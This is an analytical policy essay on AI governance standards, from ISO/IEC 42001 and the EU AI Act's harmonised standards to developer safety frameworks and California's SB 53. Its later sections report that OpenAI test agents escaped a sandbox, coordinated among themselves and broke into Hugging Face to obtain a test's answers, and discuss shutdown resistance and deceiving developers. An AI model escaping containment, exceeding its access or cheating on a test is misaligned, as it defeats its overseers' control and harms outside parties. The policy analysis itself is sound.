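An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI risk, not how well its products work. It still has some value, because a supplier that holds one has probably put somebody in charge of AI risk and can expect to be audited again.

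Salesforce says its certificate shows that its AI practices meet "rigorous global benchmarks", which a customer could easily mistake for a claim about the product's performance. ServiceNow more accurately describes its certification as "for our AI management system".

A certificate can also cover less than a buyer expects. Suppose the hospital's medicine-ordering agent runs on an OpenAI model that its supplier rents from Microsoft. Microsoft's certificate covers how Microsoft manages the models it offers. It does not cover how the supplier connected the agent to the hospital's ordering system, and presumably does not cover how OpenAI trained the model. If the agent orders the wrong drug, any of the three companies could be at fault, but the hospital has seen a certificate only from Microsoft.

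Certificates for products on sale also do not reach experiments on unreleased models, the work that Cihon had most wanted a standard to influence.

### Did customers make the difference?

Customers probably helped ISO/IEC 42001 spread faster than the ethics guidelines, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Salesforce presents its certificate as "a big deal for Agentforce customers", which suggests that it expects customers to care. In the 2019 interviews, five people discussed keeping track of design decisions, and Vakkuri and colleagues recorded customers' needs as a reason for three of the five. The researchers concluded that developers usually thought about responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law, and seldom as an ethical matter.

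However, sellers' announcements do not prove what buyers want. A large number of contracts requiring 42001, or a survey of buyers who had turned down a supplier without it, would be stronger evidence. The comparison is also somewhat biased against *Ethically Aligned Design*, because a company that follows a free book leaves no public record of doing so.

The fairer comparison is with the IEEE's certificate, which was available two years before ISO and the IEC published 42001. If companies had only wanted something to show their customers, they could have applied to the IEEE. Timing may partly explain why more companies applied for 42001, because most of the rush to sell AI products came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Convenience probably explains more, since large software companies can often reuse their work on information security certificates for 42001, while the IEEE requires a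 separate case about each product's ethics. Applying for 42001 was therefore fairly easy, so a customer's request may have been enough to get companies to do it.

Outside pressure can also lead developers to do no more than the rules require. The interviewee from the healthcare company said that its developers thought about ethics "even less" because the regulations were already so clear. Vakkuri and colleagues took the interview as a sign that regulation raises awareness, but this remark suggests the opposite. In their later survey, 36% of those who answered thought they had no responsibility beyond meeting mandatory standards. If buyers likewise treat compliance with 42001 as sufficient, a supplier will have little commercial reason to look for risks that its auditor doesn't ask about.

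## Did governments build the standards into policy and law?

Governments took definitions and a method for managing risk from ISO and the IEC, but there is little sign that they took anything specific from the IEEE's guidelines. The European Union went furthest by giving standards a formal role in its AI Act. It then found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for that role, asked for new European standards, and postponed much of the law when those standards were late.

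### Principles from the EU, the OECD and UNESCO

In April 2019, a month after the IEEE's first edition came out, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles that May. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. All three bodies asked for transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, much as the IEEE did.

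The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because almost everyone writing AI principles asked for the same things. In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues in Zurich compared 84 sets of AI principles and found transparency in 73 of them.

The EU's expert group has the best-documented links to the IEEE. Its 52 members included Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE's Initiative, and Jaan Tallinn, who had sat on the Initiative's committee on human values. The group also named the IEEE's P7000 projects as an example of useful standards. The shared members could have brought ideas from the IEEE to the group, but their membership doesn't prove that they did, and naming the projects did not commit anyone to follow them.

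The IEEE also contributed indirectly to the EU's list of principles. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues summarised what many people already agreed on by condensing six sets of principles into five. Only one of the six sets came from the IEEE's second draft. The EU's experts, who included Floridi, acknowledged this work and chose four principles that closely match it: human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness and "explicability".

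A better test of the IEEE's influence is whether governments adopted ideas that were unusual when it proposed them. Its guidelines treat well-being as a main measure of success, and the OECD's first principle also mentions well-being. But the IEEE more likely took the idea from the OECD, which had published statistics on well-being since 2011 and whose work on measuring it the IEEE cited. UNESCO's advice that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI resembles the IEEE's advice about which decisions machines should not make, but campaigners against autonomous weapons had been making the same demand for years.

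The IEEE's chapter on very capable AI had even less influence. The EU's experts mentioned superintelligence only as a possible long-term concern that many people thought unrealistic. The OECD came closer to the chapter's concerns in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. But ChatGPT had been out for over a year by then, and the OECD could easily have thought of this without the IEEE's 2016 draft.

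In the clearest case of shared wording, a standards body seems to have borrowed from governments. In May 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". SC 42, which was still settling its own definition that spring, used the same phrase in its 2022 vocabulary. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined" and allowed for "explicit or implicit" objectives, and the final AI Act follows the new wording.

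It is harder to say who borrowed the word "trustworthy". SC 42's parent committee proposed trustworthiness as a topic in 2017, well before the EU's guidelines appeared, so the EU's expert group probably popularized the word without introducing it to the committee. Hennessy and Mügge, however, in *European standardization in flux*, call the EU the first and chief proponent of "trustworthy AI", and find the idea later in the OECD's principles and SC 42's 2020 report.

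### American plans and frameworks

In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan how the federal government should take part in writing AI standards. Since 1995, Congress has told agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical instead of writing their own. The plan NIST delivered in August followed that approach. It asked agencies to learn about AI standards, fund research on trustworthiness, work with companies, and cooperate with other countries. It also suggested that agencies decide, for each subject, whether to monitor the standards work, join it, try to influence it, or lead it.

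NIST did not tell any agency to adopt a particular standard, which was consistent with its warning about premature standards. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes the American government as mainly a convenor and one participant among many. This approach depends on people being able to afford to participate. Congress had provided for a pilot programme of grants to build up standards work, but Kerry noted in March 2024 that the programme had not yet been funded.

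NIST borrowed much more directly in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the framework draws heavily on ISO's risk management standards and on ISO/IEC terminology. NIST credits its definition of an AI system to the OECD and to SC 42's vocabulary, though it leaves out "human-defined". It takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, which it cites; SC 42 modelled its own guidance on the same general guide.

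NIST also says in its framework that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, its development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. This is stricter than the ISO/IEC guidance, under which an organisation's own managers could formally accept such a risk. But the framework is voluntary, and the organisation still decides which risks are unacceptable.

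American states have given these documents some legal weight. In May 2024, five months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Companies that use such systems need a reasonable programme for managing risk, and the law names NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as measures of what is reasonable. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act.

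### How a European standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act classes software that decides which patients an emergency department should see first as high-risk. A company that sells such software has to manage its risks, use suitable data, let people oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how accurate the software must be or how to test it. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, as it has done for other products since 1985.

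The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. They accepted the request, according to the Commission, which amended it in 2025 to match the final Act.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, then drafts the standards. It can write its own text or adopt one from ISO and the IEC, with or without changes. According to Hennessy and Mügge, by November 2025 it had 40 standards published or in progress and intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards. About 20 of SC 42's documents overlapped with this plan, so the earlier international work was still useful. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but only national standards bodies decide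 on standards the Commission has requested.

Seven Commission officials observe the committee. According to the European Commission, they explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. Its reviewers ask, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether different people could repeat the tests. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

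Citation gives the standard its legal effect. The law then presumes that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard also meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as a draft request from the European Commission puts it. If the triage company follows a cited standard on cybersecurity, a regulator must presume that its security is adequate, but this presumption doesn't extend to accuracy. Proving compliance without a standard will usually take more work and leave the company less certain of the result.

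The European Parliament or a member state may object to a cited standard. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it, or withdraw it, which ends the presumption of conformity.

This system covers high-risk uses of AI. For general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, the EU relied on a code of practice instead.

### Why the ISO/IEC standards were not enough

One of the ten areas is the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an already finished standard for managing AI, and ruled it unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for. In 2023, the Commission's research centre had similarly criticised ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk management, for dealing with risks to an organisation, whereas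 the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The difference could change a decision. Suppose the triage company learns that its software ranks one urgent patient in 500 too low. A fix would delay the launch by six months and cost €2 million in sales. Under ISO's broad definition, the possible loss of sales is also a risk, and managers can weigh it against the danger to patients. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the lost sales are a cost of compliance, and the company can't use them to offset the danger.

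The gap is probably narrower in practice than the definitions suggest. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act cover effects on outsiders, and both let the company judge first whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The important difference is that a regulator enforcing the Act can reject that judgement, while a 42001 auditor mostly checks the process.

CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, on quality management for the Act. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act's obligations. The draft also maps its clauses to those of 42001, so a company already certified to 42001 can reuse some of its work.

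### Late standards and a postponed law

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that the European standards should be ready by early 2025. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. A year later it still had no standards to cite, and it told the EU's ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay.

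Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Without standards by then, the triage company would have had to guess how accurate its software needed to be, and might have had to redo the work when a standard appeared.

The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June, and the amendment has been in force since July. It postponed the duties for systems such as triage and hiring software by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU did not postpone the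 duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

The delay spares companies some wasted effort, but people harmed by a faulty system before December 2027 will have less protection than under the Act's original schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) also criticizes the delay, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU should have fixed this instead of only postponing the rules.

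The EU had an alternative to postponing the law when standards were late. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. Kerry had argued in 2024 that it should use this power sparingly, because if it can easily replace a standard, it can also pressure the committee writing it. That is a fair concern about routine use, but a weaker argument once a deadline has passed and the other option is to suspend legal protections. Still, the Commission would have had to find its own experts and might not have been much faster.

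One standard, EN 18286, has now completed the whole process. The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gave January 2027 as the standard's publication date. CEN and CENELEC adopted it before then, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, which made it the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

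CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. None of the others, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, had reached citation before it. The triage company can therefore find out how to organise its quality management but not how often its software may be wrong. As at SC 42, the committee finished a standard for running an organisation before one for how well a system must perform.

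### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

Many of the Act's requirements are about fairness as well as engineering. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of every 100 male applicants for interview. It passes if it selects 41 of every 100 female applicants, which is 82% of the men's rate, and fails if it selects 39, which is 78%. American public officials chose the 80% threshold, and no calculation can show that it should be 80% instead of 90%.

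Critics object that the EU has left choices like this to private committees. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge likewise argue that engineers have no special authority to decide how much bias is acceptable, because that is an ethical question. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law might look like "a new challenge".

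The Commission's main reply is that elected lawmakers set the requirements and that it checks every standard against them before citing it. This check works well when the law is precise. But the Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements. If the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a reviewer can tell that a standard has ignored accuracy, but will find it much harder to judge whether the committee should have chosen 95% or 99%.

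Another reply is that regulators and courts can still make the final decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI standards to medical standards, which also involve difficult value judgements. Medical standards are tolerable partly because regulators approve new drugs and courts can hear expert witnesses when a patient is harmed. Similarly, a company that followed a harmonised standard could still lose a discrimination case. This is some reassurance, but the person harmed has to discover the problem and bring the case, and the company can cite its compliance in its defence.

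The two sides also disagree about who is on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. The European Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both results could be right if the consultants described themselves as independent. Euronews (2025) reports that the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory identified included 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, so counting the consultants as independent would reduce the business share from 55% to 38%.

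Neither count is conclusive. According to Hennessy and Mügge, more than 1,000 experts now take part, so the 143 would be at most one in seven. The Commission does not report how many people answered the questionnaire. The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

The Commission adds that writing these standards takes industry expertise, and that it funds other groups to take part. It gives the European consumer group on standards about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, for work on all subjects. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Access is worse at the international level, where some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from small-business and trade union groups to take part as liaison organisations. European committees can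 therefore adopt international texts that such groups had no chance to influence.

European judges have made the secrecy harder to defend. In 2016, in a case about defective building stone in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards to people who asked for them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so there is no similar right to see how the committee wrote it. But people can influence the text only before citation, which is when they most need to know who is arguing for what.

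Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

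The Commission had already proposed changes in October. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, make harmonised standards free to read, and place new transparency duties on the bodies that write them. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. That might allow the IEEE, which cannot write harmonised standards under the present rules, to contribute to standards used in European law. The Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal.

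## Where were the safety norms for the most capable AI written instead?

AI developers wrote the first safety rules for the most capable models in 2023. Governments then persuaded more companies to write their own, and by September 2025 the EU and California had given some of these rules legal force. The ITU, the IEEE, ISO and the IEC contributed very little. The process took two years, less than the three that ISO allows by default for a single standard.

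### Developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first one that month. OpenAI followed with a draft in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

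Anthropic borrowed the idea from laboratories that take stricter precautions with deadlier germs. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could break into a bank's computers. It prepares 20 practice break-ins and decides, before training the model, that completing 10 of them without help would cross a threshold. If the model completes 4, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it completes 12, the developer cannot release it until it has added the stronger safeguards listed in its framework.

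The developer chooses the tests, the threshold and the safeguards. In 2023, only its reputation and its own staff held it to those choices.

### From promises to law

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. In the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

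The commitments came six months after the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They are voluntary and carry no penalty, though a government could embarrass a company that broke them.

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. World leaders agreed at Seoul to link the institutes in an international network, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*. But the British institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let it test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had still not given it the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The institutes have mostly contributed testing methods and expertise, and have left others to write the rules.

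The EU had more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Bengio, who had told the ITU's 2017 summit that human-level AI was very far off, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Drafting began in September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

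A developer that signs the code's safety chapter has to write a safety framework, test for dangers such as loss of control, and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to convince the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

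California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, when he also asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 began in January 2025, and that July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded it using the experts' recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025.

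In *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. The law therefore requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it if they have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

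The law holds a developer to whatever it wrote in its own framework. If the developer in the example promised outside testing of every model and then skipped it, the state could take it to court. Skipping the testing would break no rule if the developer had never promised it, although the framework must describe how the developer approaches outside testing. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

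Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers in full, and a much smaller share for the largest. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

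A company that writes the framework it must follow can also claim to know best what the framework means. An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

### The 2016 advice beside later practice

Several of these rules resemble the advice that the IEEE's committee on very capable AI had published in 2016.

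| Subject | IEEE committee, 2016 | Practice by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Impartial experts from several fields follow a project from the start | Developers review their own models; SB 53 makes large ones describe how they use outside assessors |
| Triggers for special review | Decide in advance which events count, such as a system doing far better than expected | Frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the EU code use thresholds for dangerous capabilities or risks |
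| Safe test environments | Build secure environments and ways to cut a system off from the outside world | Developers test in sandboxes; SB 53 does not specify how well to isolate them |
| Shutdown | Build systems that would ideally help their operators shut them down | SB 53 and the EU code treat loss of control as a risk; SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism |
| Sharing safety research | Share safety work across companies and borders | Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing"; SB 53 requires public summaries of risk assessments |
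| Raising concerns | Researchers can tell the wider research community without fear of retribution | SB 53 protects some employees who tell managers, the attorney general or federal authorities |

The triggers match most closely, but a capability threshold catches only dangers that somebody thought to test for. The committee's trigger for unexpectedly good performance would also catch a model that was surprisingly strong at something no one had listed. The later practice is stricter in one respect, because a developer whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards, whereas the committee asked only for a review.

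Rules on shutdown have made less progress. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and SB 53 dropped that requirement. Even the vetoed bill's requirement would not have covered the harder problem of corrigibility, which is whether the model would resist being shut down.

Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 mentions the IEEE, and no known document traces a developer's framework to the 2016 chapter. The best evidence of a connection is that some of the same people were involved. Paul Christiano, a member of the 2016 committee, later founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute. Dario Amodei, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Christiano and others, runs Anthropic.

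The chapter probably resembles the developers' norms because the committee and the developers drew on the same safety research. Christiano and Amodei were working on these problems before the IEEE published anything about them, and would presumably have taken the same ideas to their later jobs if the committee had never met. These links therefore don't show that the chapter influenced the developers.

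### The July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

This was an experiment inside a laboratory, the kind of activity Cihon had expected to be hardest to cover with standards. At least three sets of rules could have applied to it.

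Some of these norms were written in OpenAI's own framework. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. The public can't easily judge whether OpenAI handled this risk well, because the law keeps those summaries out of public records.

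SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but this rule did not apply to the attack. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out the gap in July. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm from an AI cyberattack counts only if it comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

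Those are high thresholds for a reporting rule. Industries that investigate accidents seriously also collect near misses, because these are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. California's lawmakers apparently wanted to spare developers from reporting every minor problem, which is reasonable, but their thresholds excluded one of the most important AI incidents of the year.

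The EU's code was the third possibility. Its signatories are expected to report serious incidents, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it is debatable whether the EU's rules applied to this experiment.

Most of what the public learned came from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and a contractor, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. That is more access than companies usually give outsiders, but OpenAI could have refused it. According to The Decoder, soon after the break-in became public, METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers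 investigate the worst ones or review the findings.

On 16 November California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, any profits OpenAI made from them, and $2,500 for each violation.

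*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided the case.

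So the state is relying on general laws that existed long before SB 53. These laws are flexible, but they don't specify in advance how well a developer has to isolate a test. A standard could have specified that. An auditor can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, who holds its passwords, and whether a person sees its alarms. Of everything the IEEE's committee recommended in 2016, secure test environments were probably the easiest to turn into requirements. A standard might not have changed the result, since agents this capable may find holes that an auditor missed, but it would have given the company and the court something to measure the precautions against.

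### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

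The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Their letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

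The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. OpenAI has not said what information was involved.

The norm that best fits this case is the IEEE committee's advice that researchers should be free to raise safety concerns with the wider research community, which clearly includes outside evaluators such as METR. But nobody could enforce that advice, and OpenAI had never agreed to it.

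SB 53 can be enforced, but it protects fewer people and fewer conversations. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include these three. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, and they must report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so even if everything Korbak said is true, a court might find that his conversations with METR were not protected, though any warnings to his managers could be.

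Once a qualifying employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. The law also bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making these reports. But according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

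### Weak rules that can change quickly

Both events support the complaint that developers' own rules are too weak. A developer decides what to test, judges the result, and often chooses which outsiders may look at its work. Even a developer that takes the process seriously can reach the right conclusion for a poor reason.

Suppose a developer tests its model on 20 practice break-ins, the model completes only 4, and the developer publishes a report saying that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That conclusion is probably right, because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm. But the report may contain little evidence that the safeguards work or that training gave the model the goals its makers intended.

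If the next model completes 12, those gaps will start to matter, and the developer's methods may not reveal a problem. Outsiders can point this out in advance only if the developer writes down its reasoning and lets them examine it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show them the gaps.

The main argument for developers' rules is that developers can revise them quickly. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, and by 26 August it said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. If developers had needed a committee's approval to change how they test models' hacking ability, they would still have been using tests designed for much weaker models.

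However, a developer can also loosen its rules quickly. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change, but the policy still allows for the race that Cihon had feared. SB 53 would now require OpenAI to publish a justification for such a change, but would not prevent it.

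Speed also matters more for some rules than for others. Tests and thresholds have to keep up with the models, but a duty to report near misses, or a rule about whom a worried employee may talk to, could stay the same for years. Developers have the least reason to write strict versions of these longer-lasting rules, which mainly protect other people. But after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Companies may accept a duty more readily once their competitors have to meet it too.

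### Proposals to bring the standards bodies back

Since 2024, several researchers have looked for a useful role for standards bodies in the safety of the most capable AI. Fort proposed that the government safety institutes should help, because they have technical experts and can speak for the public. She compared three groups of countries that could work together.

The eleven signatories of a declaration at the Seoul summit (ten countries and the EU) would have the expertise and could move fast, but the rest of the world would have little reason to regard their standards as legitimate. Fort thought this group best suited to subjects that depend on shared values, such as safety thresholds. Adding China would slow the work but could build trust, and the larger group could perhaps start with incident response plans. A group as broad as SC 42 would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest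 and have the least expertise.

The proposal accounts for the fact that no single forum is best for everything. Its weakness is that it depends on governments continuing to want the institutes to do this work. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, were more doubtful about the standards bodies. They interviewed 50 experts in 2025 about standards for fairness in large language models. Several said that OpenAI and some other developers were largely absent from the committees. A language model works well without a shared standard, unlike a Wi-Fi router. Interviewees also doubted the value of certifying a model that might change soon afterwards, and one estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

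Roberts and Ziosi concluded that bodies such as ISO should work on "trailing-edge" problems, where people already broadly agree on good practice, rather than "leading-edge" ones. For instance, ISO could write a standard requiring developers to test their models before release, while a safety institute or an industry group such as MLCommons supplied the tests and updated them every few months. They opposed replacing the older bodies altogether, because companies have little incentive, without outside pressure, to write strict rules about harm to others, and because governments already know how to use ISO's standards.

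This division of labour is sensible because tests go out of date faster than duties. The evidence for it covers only fairness, and the researchers did not claim that fairness represents every subject. But fairness is a relatively mature field, and if committees struggle to agree on how to measure it in a language model, they will probably find it even harder to agree on a test for hidden goals.

Standards that wait for agreement also risk always coming too late. A serious escape may already have happened by the time everyone agrees on how to isolate a dangerous model. A committee could reduce this risk by starting with basic precautions that no developer disputes in principle, such as keeping a log of escapes.

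European and Californian law both give standards a role. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models replaces it. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. From 2027, the state's technology department must also consider international standards in its annual recommendations on whether to change which models and developers the law covers.

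The standards bodies have not yet filled that gap. SC 42 has been updating its vocabulary to include terms for advanced AI, as Roberts and Ziosi note, and the IEEE's open projects include the security of generative models and the commercial use of agents. Neither would establish when a model is too dangerous to release or how to contain it during a test. California's requirement won't force them to fill the gap, because a developer can probably satisfy it by explaining why its framework draws on very few international standards.
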